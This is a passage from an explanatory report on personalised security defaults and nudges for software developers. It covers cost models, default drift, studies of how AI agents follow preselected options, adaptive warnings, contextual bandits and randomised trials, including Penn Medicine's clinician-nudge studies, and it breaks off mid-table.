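Secure settings do not suit every service. A test service that handles only invented data may not need encryption, and an old machine may be unable to use it. A personalised default could save developers from changing the setting in such cases, but it will sometimes remove a protection that a service needs.

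Suppose a company runs 1,000 services, of which 900 need the secure setting and 100 are valid exceptions. Developers keep whatever default they get for 80% of the services and choose correctly for the rest. A service left insecure by mistake costs the company an average of 50 units from break-ins and repairs, while one left secure by mistake costs 5 from delays and workarounds.

If the default is secure everywhere, developers keep it on 80 of the 100 exceptions, for a total loss of 80 × 5 = 400. If it is insecure everywhere, they keep it on 720 of the 900 services that need protection, for a total loss of 720 × 50 = 36,000.

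Now suppose the assistant personalises the default. It spots 90% of the exceptions, but also misclassifies 5% of the other services as exceptions. The 10 exceptions it misses cost 10 × 0.8 × 5 = 40. The 45 services it misclassifies cost 45 × 0.8 × 50 = 1,800. The total is 1,840, more than four times the cost of the uniform secure default, even though the assistant classifies 94.5% of the services correctly.

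| Default | Services wrongly left secure | Services wrongly left insecure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure for all | 80 | 0 | 400 |
| Insecure for all | 0 | 720 | 36,000 |
| Personalised, 5% misclassified | 8 | 36 | 1,840 |
| Personalised, 1% misclassified | 8 | 7.2 | 400 |

To find the break-even point, let *m* be the share of the 900 services that the assistant misclassifies. The personalised default costs 40 + 36,000*m*, which equals 400 when *m* is 1%. In general, personalising pays only if

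*m* < (share of exceptions spotted) × (exceptions ÷ other services) × (cost of a wrong secure setting ÷ cost of a wrong insecure one)

which here is 0.9 × 100/900 × 5/50 = 0.01.

The share of services the assistant can misclassify depends heavily on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong insecure setting cost 500 instead of 50, the limit would be only 0.1%. It would rise to 9% if half of the services were exceptions. Getting better at spotting exceptions hardly raises the limit, since even an assistant that found every one could misclassify only 1.1%.

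The 80% drops out of the formula because it multiplies every cost equally. This assumes people are as likely to keep a wrong secure setting as a wrong insecure one, which is doubtful. A wrong secure setting tends to break something, so the developer notices, while a service without encryption seems to run normally. If developers kept only 40% of the wrong secure settings, the uniform secure default would cost 200 and the limit would fall to 0.5%.

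The assumption that everyone else chooses correctly is optimistic, given how poorly Mousavi and colleagues' participants did. Developers make their own choice for 180 of the 900 services that need protection. If they wrongly chose the insecure setting for a tenth of those, every policy would cost 900 more. The break-even point would stay the same, but the company would gain more by having someone review departures from the secure setting than by perfecting its predictions.

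The example also treats the services as separate, although an attacker who gets into one can often reach others. The assistant's mistakes may also cluster. An average misclassification rate of 1% could mean that it is wrong about nearly every service belonging to one developer whose habits it has misread.

The assistant needs to be at least 91% sure that a service is an exception before presetting the insecure option, because doing so saves 5 if the service is an exception and loses 50 if it is not. To be 95% confident that an assistant stays under the 1% limit, an auditor would have to check about 300 randomly chosen services that need protection and find none misclassified.

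A safer design keeps the secure default and uses the prediction only to decide when to ask. In the example, the assistant would flag 135 services as possible exceptions and ask the developer about each. If she always answered correctly, the only remaining loss would be the 40 units from missed exceptions, so asking would be worthwhile if each question took less than about 2.7 units of her time. But if she wrongly approved more than seven of the 45 misclassified services, the company would be better off not asking, even if the questions took no time.

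Personalising is easier to justify when both kinds of mistake do little harm. If each did 5 units of harm, as might be the case for a log file's format, personalising would be justified even if the assistant misclassified up to 10% of the services. It is also reasonable when all the options are secure, such as when the assistant picks the approved encryption package that suits the developer's programming language. An assistant can also strengthen a setting without asking, as long as the developer can easily undo the change.

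### How one exception becomes the default

Personalised defaults often come from a person's past choices, and a single exception can be enough to create one. Suppose the developer turns off certificate checks for a test server because she made its certificate herself and no authority has vouched for it. The assistant stores this as "prefers certificate checks off" and presets the checks to off for her next service. She is busy and leaves them off, which the assistant counts as confirmation. A few months later, the assistant applies the setting to a service that handles real card numbers, without anyone having decided to turn off the checks there.

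This is default drift, a kind of feedback loop, and it can badly distort the record. Using the numbers from the cost example, suppose that 90% of the developer's services need the secure setting, and that she keeps 80% of defaults and otherwise chooses correctly. She ends up with the insecure setting on 2% of her services if the default is secure, and on 82% if it is insecure. Her needs and judgement are the same in both cases, but an assistant that looked only at her final settings would infer that she values security under the secure default and dislikes it under the insecure one.

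Her active changes are much more informative. Under the insecure default, she would still switch the protection on for 18% of her services and never switch it off. An assistant should therefore record what the default was each time and not count a kept default as evidence of a preference.

The assistant should also attach each exception to the service concerned, not to the person, so that a test server can keep its self-signed certificate without affecting the next project. Each exception needs a reason and an end date, and using the setting should not extend that date. A limit like GitHub's, which removes only unused preferences, might never remove a default that has drifted, because such a default is in constant use.

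Browsers face a similar problem when someone chooses to visit a site despite a certificate warning. If the browser forgets the decision at once, the person sees the warning so often that they respond to it less and less, which is known as habituation, but if it remembers the decision forever, the exception becomes permanent. Gorski and colleagues cite two studies that concluded that the risk of habituation falls after a week. Their own warnings for developers included an instruction for switching each one off in future runs, with no end date. Only one participant used it, but in a real project that warning could stay off long after the reason for ignoring it had gone.

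A company can detect drift by keeping the original secure settings as a reference and regularly counting how many services differ from them. If that number rises while the number of approved exceptions does not, the defaults have probably drifted.

### Assistants that keep defaults themselves

Assistants increasingly fill in forms and settings for their users, so they encounter defaults too. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight language models on a game that other researchers had already tried on people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what each contains. In some rounds, the game first offers one basket as the default.

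People chose that basket 51% of the time when the game did not offer it as the default and 88% of the time when it did. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it about as often as people did without the default, but essentially always with it. With the default, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose to 99% and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 94%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to the human 88%. GPT-4o mini was also more sensitive to the default than people were.

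Accepting the default was often sensible in this game because the default was the basket with the most prizes, and both people and models scored higher when they were offered it. However, a model that always accepts the default does so even when another basket is better. Asking the models to reason step by step did not solve this problem.

Those models are now old. A later version of the research, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (2026), reports that newer models that reason before answering can drop to a human level of sensitivity, but they do so inconsistently and require substantial computing power.

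In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in a simulated online grocery shop. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. The 3,600 agents each bought six products, choosing between two options every time. The researchers varied which option the nudge favoured, so an agent unaffected by it would pick the favoured option half the time.

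When the shop preselected a product, agents bought it about 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with reasoning set to high. Most of the improvement came from the larger models. But when the shop said that a product had the highest customer satisfaction, agents chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work on an agent but does not make it immune.

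Small changes in wording can matter even more. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested four GPT-5 models with reasoning switched off, as well as Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. In one game, each model saw a pre-filled number and then decided how much to take from a shared resource, from 0 to 30 tokens. The researchers measured how likely the model was to give the pre-filled number.

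One of the defaults was 26, a number that no sensible strategy for the game leads to. GPT-5.4 had a 27% chance of choosing it when told that the value was "pre-selected for you" and that the model could change it. The chance was 88% when the prompt instead called the value "pre-filled" and said that the model could keep it or choose another. On average, models followed the default least when invited to select whatever number they preferred, but GPT-5.1 still chose 26 in 97% of cases with that wording.

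None of these experiments involved security settings or the strongest models available in December 2026. The grocery agents also had no instructions about which products their user liked, so accepting the preselected one did no obvious harm. An agent told to encrypt everything might well ignore a default that leaves encryption off.

An agent that sets up services could make drift worse. It may keep an insecure preset that a developer would have noticed. If the assistant then records this as the developer's own choice, it counts in the preset's favour even though no person looked at it. The record should therefore show whether a person or an agent made each choice.

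A buyer can test whether defaults and wording affect an agent's choices by giving it the same task twice, once with the secure option preselected and once with the insecure one, and then repeating both runs with different wording on the settings page. If the outcome changes, the buyer should write its security rules into the agent's instructions and have separate software check the finished settings before the service goes live.

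## Adapting the presentation and choosing a nudge for each person

Even with secure defaults, the assistant has to warn the developer about outdated components, and she still closes the warnings. The assistant can adapt the timing, detail and explanation of each warning, or choose a different nudge for her than for her colleagues. There is better evidence for adapting to what someone is doing at the moment than to what kind of person they are.

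### Choosing the moment

Timing is the easiest thing to adapt, because it requires no profile of the user. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested an assistant that suggested code improvements without being asked. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their own work. It offered suggestions when a developer's request was ambiguous, when a developer rejected an AI edit, and just after a commit, the step that records a finished set of changes. Developers engaged with 52% of suggestions at natural breaks such as a commit, and dismissed 62% of those that arrived in the middle of a task.

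The suggestions also differed in content, so timing may not explain the whole gap. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, whereas after a rejected edit it explained or replaced an idea the developer had just turned down. Developers are less likely to engage with the second kind of suggestion whenever it appears. Engagement is also only a proxy, since a developer can open a suggestion without improving the code.

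*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 398 unprompted offers of help to programmers. They engaged with 53% of the offers and ignored or missed 35%, while 12% disrupted their work. Offers between subtasks worked best, except those made after a finished block of code. Programmers finish blocks so often that responding to each one produced too many messages, and they ignored about half of them. Selecting code or writing a comment was a poor sign that someone wanted help.

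The payment developer's assistant could therefore hold routine warnings until she commits her code. It could use the same rule for every developer, since the rule depends only on what each one is doing at the time. But a warning about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting should appear at once, because her next commit may be a day away.

### Adjusting the detail

Some systems also try to measure how much information a person can take in. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one for pilots working through a preflight checklist in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. A sensor on the pilot's head tracks blood oxygen in the front of the brain with near-infrared light. Software uses these readings to label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or optimal. A language model then follows 28 rules to choose guidance based on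 the labels and the pilot's current task and gaze.

An overloaded pilot mainly sees a ghostly hand pointing to the next control, with any words cut to the essentials. An underloaded pilot gets speech, text and more background detail, which should keep them engaged.

Eight licensed pilots did the checklist with the adaptive guidance, with guidance that varied randomly in form, and with a paper checklist and error alerts. The adaptive version kept the pilots' working memory at the optimal level more often than either alternative. It made no difference to attention, and the random version did better on perception. Wen and colleagues report faster completion in their summary, but the differences in time were not statistically significant.

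The pilots made about a third fewer errors with the paper checklist than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the guidance made the pilots complacent. In interviews, many pilots praised it for giving them the right information at the right time. A designer who had measured only mental load and satisfaction would have judged the system a success. The result is tentative because there were so few pilots, but it is a good reason to count errors directly.

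### Choosing an explanation

An assistant can also vary how it justifies a recommendation. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of explaining an AI's advice about security alerts. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. With each style of explanation, each participant classified four alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms.

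| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: a bar showing how likely the AI's verdict is to be right | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Rationale: two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual: what would have changed the verdict, sometimes with sliders to try it | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Hybrid: a confidence bar, with reasons one click away | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

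The hybrid was significantly more accurate than the confidence bar or the rationale alone, but its lead over the counterfactual could be due to chance. The written reasons were the fastest to use, partly because some people, especially novices, accepted them uncritically.

Rajhans also recommends matching the style to the person's role, by showing trainees written reasons first and senior analysts confidence bars and counterfactuals. The experiment did not test this approach, which would give trainees the style that novices trusted too readily. The results better support giving everyone the hybrid, which lets each analyst decide how far to read. It also gives the assistant less opportunity to pick the arguments a particular user likes to hear, which is a form of sycophancy.

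### What an adaptive screen costs

People learn where controls are, and an interface that moves those controls wastes some of that learning. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) measured this effect with a modified version of Microsoft Word. Twenty-three volunteers had to find and click a series of buttons, either in the usual menus or in an extra toolbar whose contents kept changing. In the predictable version, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable version, its contents changed at random. The researchers also controlled how often the toolbar contained the right button, setting it at either 50% or 70% of the time.

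People rated their sense of control at 4.7 on a seven-point scale with the predictable toolbar and 3.7 with the random one, but they were no slower with the random one. Accuracy had more effect on speed, with people finishing a set of clicks in 177 seconds at 70% accuracy and 197 seconds at 50%. They also used the toolbar more often when it had what they needed. Gajos and colleagues concluded that a learning system people cannot predict may still be worthwhile if it guesses much better than a simple rule.

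That conclusion applies better to toolbars than to warnings. A wrong guess in the experiment delayed people by a second or two, but a security analyst who looks in the usual place for a serious alert and finds nothing may assume there is none. Participants also often assumed that the random toolbar was trying to help them, so a developer could easily take a warning's new position as a sign of its importance.

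The experiment's layout, called a split interface, can avoid much of this problem. It copies the items a person probably needs into a separate area and leaves the originals where they were. The developer's assistant could likewise show three warnings in a "probably relevant" panel above a full list that always keeps the same order.

Users can also make the changes themselves. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) recounts a comparison by Findlater and McGrenere in which menus that people arranged themselves were faster to use than menus that rearranged automatically, and most participants preferred the ones they had arranged. But arranging menus takes effort, which people resent when they are short of time. ConverseMR, the mixed-reality system introduced in the paper, lets people describe in ordinary language how the interface should behave and then carries out the instruction continuously. A developer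 could tell a similar assistant to hold all but critical warnings until she commits her code, and she would know the rule because she wrote it.

Hiding detail can also leave out information that people need. One pilot who used AdaptiveCoPilot said that it gave the next step, but that after a mistake "I wasn't sure which step I needed to go back to". An assistant might classify the payment developer as an expert because she has ten years in the job, and shorten every warning to one line. But she may know a lot about card payments and still know nothing about the new kind of flaw in front of her. Hiding an explanation from an expert saves only a few seconds of reading. Even a shortened warning should name the system that the flaw affects and keep the full explanation one click away in a fixed place.

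Adaptation can also cause misunderstandings between people who work together. Under Rajhans's scheme, a trainee would read a paragraph about a suspicious login, a senior analyst would see a probability and sliders, and the incident commander would get a summary. If they discuss the case by phone, each may assume that the others know something that appeared on only one screen. The same could happen when a nurse hands over a patient at the end of a shift. Everyone should therefore be able to open the same standard view of the case. Rajhans also recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting, which would let an investigator later work out what the analyst knew.

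### Matching nudges to decision styles

An assistant can also choose among several nudges instead of adjusting one warning. The best-known positive result comes from *Nudge me right* (Peer, Egelman and colleagues, 2020), a study of passwords. Online participants imagined that they were changing the password for an email account. The page rejected their first attempt as too weak and asked for another, showing a nudge with the request to everyone except a control group. One nudge was a strength meter, and another estimated how long an attacker would take to crack the password.

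The participants also filled in questionnaires about how they make decisions, including whether they rely on intuition or on other people's advice, how much they enjoy thinking, and how well they handle numbers. In the first study, of 1,824 people, the effect of most nudges varied with these traits. For example, the meter helped people who relied heavily on others' advice but not those who relied on it little.

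Peer and colleagues then used these patterns to predict whether the meter or the crack time nudge would work better for each of 931 new people. Some received the predicted nudge, some received one of the two at random, and a control group received neither. An attacker would need about four times as long to guess the median password in the group given the predicted nudge as in the random group.

A designer who did not personalise would be unlikely to choose nudges at random, so it is fairer to compare personalised nudges with the best single nudge. Peer and colleagues took this to be the crack-time nudge, which they predicted would work best for 85% of people. The matched group still did better than people who had been given the crack-time nudge at random, by an average of 1.61 on a scale where each unit means ten times as many guesses (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 2.96).

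This gap is too large to take at face value. Giving everyone the crack time treats 85% of people the same way matching does, so the whole gain must come from the other 15%. They would need to gain 1.61 ÷ 0.15, or nearly 11 units each, so the meter would have to make their passwords tens of billions of times harder to guess. The bottom of the confidence interval would require a fiftyfold improvement, which is more believable. The crack time also may not have been the better nudge in this sample, since people who received it at random had a median password hardly stronger than the control group's. The study is a promising first test, but it probably overstates the benefit of matching.

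Four of the same researchers had already tried to match browser warnings to decision styles, with little success. In *Personalized Security Messaging*, Malkin, Mathur and colleagues (2017) hired people online to review the designs of banking websites. One site was a decoy that showed what looked like a browser warning about an invalid certificate. The researchers added one of six sentences to the warning, or none. For example, they expected a statistic about fraud to persuade rational decision-makers, and the advice of security experts to persuade people who depend on others.

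In the first experiment, with 662 participants, only the statistic worked as predicted. In the second, with another 614, that effect disappeared and a different one became significant, a pattern that chance tends to produce when researchers test many combinations. Only 35% of the second group could pick out the message they had just seen, and none of the predicted effects appeared among them. Each version of the warning had about 75 to 100 participants per experiment, but detecting a small effect would have required more than 781 for each comparison. The experiments are evidence against large benefits from matching, but they don't rule out small ones.

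Warberg, Acquisti and Sicker (2019), in *Can Privacy Nudges be Tailored to Individuals' Decision Making and Personality Traits?*, looked for the same kind of effect in what people choose to disclose about themselves. One of their three online experiments used a hypothetical choice, and the other two, including a replication, used real ones. They found no trait that reliably changed how people responded to the nudges.

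Few developers would want to fill in a questionnaire for their coding assistant, even if questionnaires worked. In *Towards Practical Personalized Security Nudge Schemes*, Qu, Xiao and Shi (2022) used behaviour that computer systems already log. Their laboratory experiment found that features of this behaviour were related to how strongly people responded to each of three security nudges. Using logs makes matching more practical, but the experiment looked for patterns, as Peer and colleagues' first study did. A company would still have to assign nudges using those patterns and check that this worked better than giving everyone its best single nudge.

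Large deployments of personalised nudges can produce good results without showing that the personalisation helped. *NudgeRank* reports that 84,764 users who received personalised health nudges for 12 weeks took 6.17% more steps a day than a similar group who received none. The comparison did not include a group that received unpersonalised nudges, which might have worked just as well.

### When matching pays

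*When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) makes a distinction that helps reconcile these results. People can differ greatly in how they respond to a nudge, but matching nudges to people helps only when the best nudge differs from person to person. If an explanation helps novices a lot and experts a little, but helps both more than a reminder does, everyone should get the explanation.

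Their model shows how much it can pay. For two nudges, let *d* be the average lead of the better one, and let *s* be the standard deviation, across people, of the difference between the two nudges' results. If responses follow a bell curve, the most that matching can add to the better nudge is

gain = *s* × φ(*d*/*s*) − *d* × [1 − Φ(*d*/*s*)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. Suppose *s* is 3 percentage points. If the nudges are equally good on average, perfect matching adds 1.2 points. If one leads by 2 points, it adds 0.45, and if one leads by 6, it adds only 0.03, because hardly anyone does better with the weaker nudge.

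The spread *s* depends on how much people vary in their response to each nudge (σ) and on how closely their responses to the two nudges are correlated (ρ):

*s* = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If largely the same people respond to both nudges, ρ is high and matching adds little. In the example with a 2-point lead, raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.875 halves *s* and cuts the gain from 0.45 points to 0.06. Five differently worded reminders are therefore poorly suited to matching. A reminder, a preselected upgrade and an offer of help from a colleague are better suited because they address different reasons for not acting.

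Malkin and colleagues' messages differed by only one sentence in a warning that many people barely read, so responses to them were probably highly correlated. They also used psychological theory to match messages to people, while Peer and colleagues fitted their matches to data from the first study. Matching may also work better for passwords, because people have to act on the password page but can leave a browser warning out of habit. Chance is also a plausible explanation for at least part of the difference.

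Shchetkina and Berman tested their model on two large experiments with text messages encouraging flu vaccination. At two American health systems, the best single message led to a vaccination rate of 31.5%, and they estimated that matching would raise this to 37.3%, a relative gain of 18%. At Walmart, the corresponding figures were 31.2% and 32.4%, a gain of 4%. Both gains come from the most successful of five matching methods. The other four gave gains of 3% to 11% at the health systems and 0% to 3% at Walmart.

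The main difference was that the health systems had extra information, such as vaccination history, smoking status and the date of the message. When Shchetkina and Berman used only the kinds of information that both experiments had, the measured variation between people at the health systems fell by two-thirds, almost to Walmart's level. This suggests that an assistant at work should use what someone did in similar situations before trying to guess their personality. But the best method at the health systems relied heavily on whether a patient was Black or had high blood pressure, and few employers could justify choosing an employee's warnings on that basis.

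### Learning from each person's responses

An assistant can also learn during use which nudge to choose. The usual method is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to decide how often to play the one that has paid best so far and how often to try the others. "Contextual" means the best choice may depend on the situation.

For the developer's warnings, it would work like this:

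1. The assistant notes the context, such as the severity of the flaw and whether she has just made a commit.
2. It predicts how likely each permitted nudge is to succeed in that context.
3. It usually chooses the nudge with the best prediction, but sometimes explores by choosing another.
4. It observes the result, for instance whether she has safely upgraded the component within a week.
5. It updates its prediction for the nudge it used, and repeats the process at the next warning.

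The assistant has to explore different nudges because it sees only the result of the one it chose. If the first reminder happens to fail and it never sends another, it cannot discover that reminders usually work. One-off experiments also lack results for the nudges a person didn't receive. To estimate individual effects in its field study of electricity and hot water use, *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* had to predict what each participant would have consumed under every condition, since nobody could be in more than one at a time.

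Thompson sampling explores more when the evidence is weak. HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that encourages physical activity, uses a version of it to decide five times a day whether to send each person a suggestion. The probability of sending a suggestion equals the estimated probability that sending one is better than sending nothing, so if that estimate is 70%, the software sends a suggestion 70% of the time (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Did we personalize?*).

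The hardest problem is how little data one person provides. Suppose the developer accepts the first three reminders she receives. Her acceptance rate is 100%, but three reminders are too few to expect her to accept the next hundred. The assistant can start instead from a population prior, an estimate based on other users. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose two numbers work like counts of earlier acceptances and refusals. A prior of Beta(9,11) treats a new user as if she had already accepted 9 reminders and refused 11, which gives an expected acceptance rate of 9/20, or 45%.

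Her three acceptances change this to Beta(12,11), so the estimate becomes 12/23, or 52%. If she accepted 30 out of 30, it would be 39/50, or 78%, because her own record gradually outweighs everyone else's as it grows.

Now suppose that the assistant could offer a preselected upgrade instead. She has never seen one, but other users accept it more often than reminders, so its prior is Beta(11,9), with a mean of 55%. Even with her perfect record on reminders, the upgrade has a slightly higher estimated chance of acceptance. Thompson sampling draws a random value from each nudge's distribution and picks the nudge with the higher value, so it would choose the reminder about 42% of the time. If it tries the upgrade and she refuses, the upgrade's estimate falls to 11/21, or 52%, which is almost equal to the reminder's.

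The strength of the prior matters as much as its average. Beta(0.9,1.1) also has an average of 45%, but it counts as only two earlier responses, so three acceptances would raise the estimate to 78%. Designers should set the strength by measuring how much established users really differ. Beta(9,11) implies that about two-thirds of people have true acceptance rates between 34% and 56%. If the real spread is wider, the assistant will adapt to unusual people too slowly. A prior from the wrong population causes a similar problem, for example if estimates from students are used for a team of security specialists.

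Even a well-designed bandit can appear to have learned something about a person when it has not. Ghosh and colleagues found striking patterns in the records of the 91 HeartSteps users. For one person, suggestions seemed to work only at times of day when their activity was steady. Because the software chooses partly at random, such patterns can arise by luck. The researchers propose simulating the same users many times without the supposed pattern, rerunning the algorithm each time, and counting how often an equally striking pattern appears. A buyer whose vendor advertises personalisation could ask for this check. The assistant also needs to log the probability of each choice it makes, which will be useful for randomised tests of the nudges.

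### Exploring when someone could get hurt

Exploration means giving some people an option that currently looks worse, or that nobody knows enough about, to find out how well it works. A person who receives a badly timed suggestion to take a walk loses very little. But when a hospital's assistant experiments on a doctor, the patient bears the risk. If the assistant normally reminds doctors to check kidney function before they prescribe a certain drug, withholding the reminder as an experiment could leave some patients without the check. Those patients would not know about the experiment and could not refuse to take part.

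Suppose the assistant works on a live computer system, handles 2,000 security warnings a year and hides 5% of them as an experiment. If 2% of the 100 hidden warnings concern flaws that attackers would use, the experiment leaves two such flaws open. The harm may not show up in the results in time, because a break-in may not happen for months. Even if none of the 100 hidden warnings led to a break-in, the true rate of break-ins per hidden warning could still be as high as 3%.

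Before the assistant starts learning, designers should therefore decide what it may try. HeartSteps never sends a notification while the person is driving, even if the algorithm predicts it would help. Likewise, the payment system's assistant should always show critical warnings promptly, but it could experiment with the wording of an explanation or the order of two equally safe upgrades. The hospital's assistant could vary how a reminder looks if clinicians have agreed that every version is clear enough. To find out whether it can drop the reminder, the hospital should run a proper clinical study, in which someone watches for harm and has the authority to stop the study.

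The assistant can try new options first on a test copy of the system, where a failed upgrade does not interrupt anyone's payments. But some decisions are too rare for the assistant to learn what works for each person. A developer might see three critical warnings in a year, and three responses barely change an estimate, as the Beta example shows. For those warnings, the assistant should show everyone the version that has worked best across all users.

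## Testing whether the nudges work and how long they last

Suppose that after a year with the assistant, the payment developer and her colleagues upgrade outdated components twice as often as before. The nudges may be the cause, but the company may also have hired more staff, or a break-in at a competitor may have worried the team. To tell whether the nudges made a difference, the company needs a randomly chosen comparison group, and what it can learn depends on what that group receives.

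### What to compare the nudges with

| Personalised nudges compared with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| No nudge | The nudges change behaviour |
| The best single nudge for everyone | Personalising adds something |
| The same nudges assigned at random | The assistant matches nudges to people better than chance does |

Suppose developers upgrade 10% of components without a nudge, 12% with randomly assigned nudges, and 14% with either personalised nudges or the best single nudge. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its personalised nudges beat both no nudge and random assignment. But sending everyone the best single nudge would work just as well, without the need to keep a user model. The comparison with the best single nudge is therefore the one buyers need most, but vendors have the least reason to run it.

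The random group is still useful because it shows how well each nudge works across all kinds of people, and so which one is best. The company should then test that nudge on new data, because the winner among several similar nudges has probably had some luck and its results will tend to look worse the second time.

### Randomising people, teams or moments

To measure a nudge's effect, a company can have the assistant withhold it from a holdout group, which is a random selection of users or moments of decision. The simplest version leaves out one developer in ten and can run for years, so it is suitable for detecting slow changes. But developers who share code affect each other's results. If a nudged developer upgrades a component, the warning also disappears for a colleague in the holdout group, and the nudge looks less effective than it is. Randomising whole teams reduces this problem but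 requires more people.

A micro-randomised trial instead randomises each time a nudge could be given. Whenever a warning arrives, the assistant randomly adds a nudge or leaves it out. Each developer is therefore in both groups many times, on good days and bad ones, and the company can learn whether the nudge works better after a commit or late in the day. The HeartSteps activity programme collects this kind of data.

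The assistant must record the probability of each choice it makes to send or withhold a reminder. Suppose developers upgrade 30% of components at quiet moments and 10% at busy ones, with or without a reminder. An assistant that has learned to favour quiet moments sends reminders at 80% of them and at 20% of busy ones. If both kinds of moment are equally common, developers upgrade 26% of components after a reminder and 14% without one, although the reminders have no effect. Dividing each result by the recorded probability of the choice that preceded it corrects this error. A result that follows a reminder sent with 80% probability then counts 1.25 times, and one that follows a reminder sent with 20% probability counts five times. With this correction, the upgrade rate is 20% both with and without reminders.

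Micro-randomised trials work best for effects that appear quickly and then fade. If Monday's reminder still influences what the developer does on Tuesday, a warning shown without a reminder on Tuesday is not a clean comparison. These trials also cannot easily show whether a year of reminders has made her stop reading them, because every developer in the trial has received reminders. To test that, the company needs a comparison group of developers who have received no reminders.

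### How many people a test needs

For two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is the success rate without the nudge and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when the nudge does nothing. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

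Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes just over 3,800 people per group, calculated as 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004. A slightly more cautious formula gives just over 3,900, which is a sensible target. Detecting a rise to 20% would take only about 200 people per group, while detecting a rise to 11% would take nearly 15,000.

Personalisation is especially hard to test because its extra benefit is usually small. In the earlier example, where one nudge outperformed another by 2 percentage points, perfect matching added 0.45 points. Detecting a rise from 12% to 12.45% would take about 83,000 people per group. Few employers could run such a test, so a vendor that sells to many of them should do it.

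Counting warnings instead of people enlarges the effective sample less than it seems to, because one developer's responses tend to be alike. If the company randomises by developer, it must multiply the required number of warnings by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of warnings each developer receives and *r* measures how alike one developer's responses are. With 20 warnings each and an *r* of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The company then needs about 11,300 warnings per group, from some 570 developers. Randomising each warning separately avoids most of this increase because differences between developers largely cancel out.

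### Prompting cancer doctors to talk about dying

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, has run some of the most informative trials of machine learning nudges for professionals. The trials concern serious illness conversations, in which a clinician asks what a patient understands about their prognosis and what matters most to them. Most people with cancer die without a documented conversation like this, partly because cancer doctors correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months.

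*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the nudges, starting at a randomly assigned time. For the first four weeks, none of the eight groups of clinics had them. Two groups then started every four weeks until all eight had them.

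An algorithm used health records to predict each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email showing how many serious illness conversations (SICs) they had recorded in the past four weeks and how they compared with their peers. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risks, all at least 10%. The list described them as patients "who may benefit from an SIC". On the morning of each appointment, the clinician got a text reminder unless they had opted out for that patient or someone had recently held the conversation.

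Clinicians documented conversations at 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the new nudges and 15.2% after. After adjusting for clinic and period, the difference was still 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). Clinicians were already getting weekly emails comparing them with their peers, so the trial measured what the new nudges added to that older one.

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks, while the nudges continued. The sample grew to 20,506 patients, and the conversation rate for high-risk patients was 3.4% without the nudges and 13.5% with them. These figures overstate the effect, because the odds of a conversation (the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one) rose about 4.5-fold before adjustment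 for clinic and period, but 2.6-fold after it (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.7). Starting from 3.4%, a 2.6-fold increase in the odds would bring the rate to roughly 8%.

Every clinic had the nudges from week 17, so the last 24 weeks had no comparison group. The higher rate persisted, but the trial cannot show how much of the increase would have lasted without the nudges. The coronavirus pandemic was also disrupting cancer care by the time the follow-up ended in April 2020.

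By the time of the next trial, the reminder texts were routine at Penn. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, therefore gave them to everyone and tested two additions on 4,450 high-risk patients. They randomised 66 clinical teams to receive weekly peer comparisons or not. Separately, they randomised patients to receive a three-question survey before their appointment, meant to prepare them for the conversation, or not. This produced four groups:

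| Group | Patients with a documented conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Reminder texts only | 11.2% |
| Texts and peer comparisons | 11.5% |
| Texts and patient survey | 11.5% |
| Texts, peer comparisons and patient survey | 14.1% |

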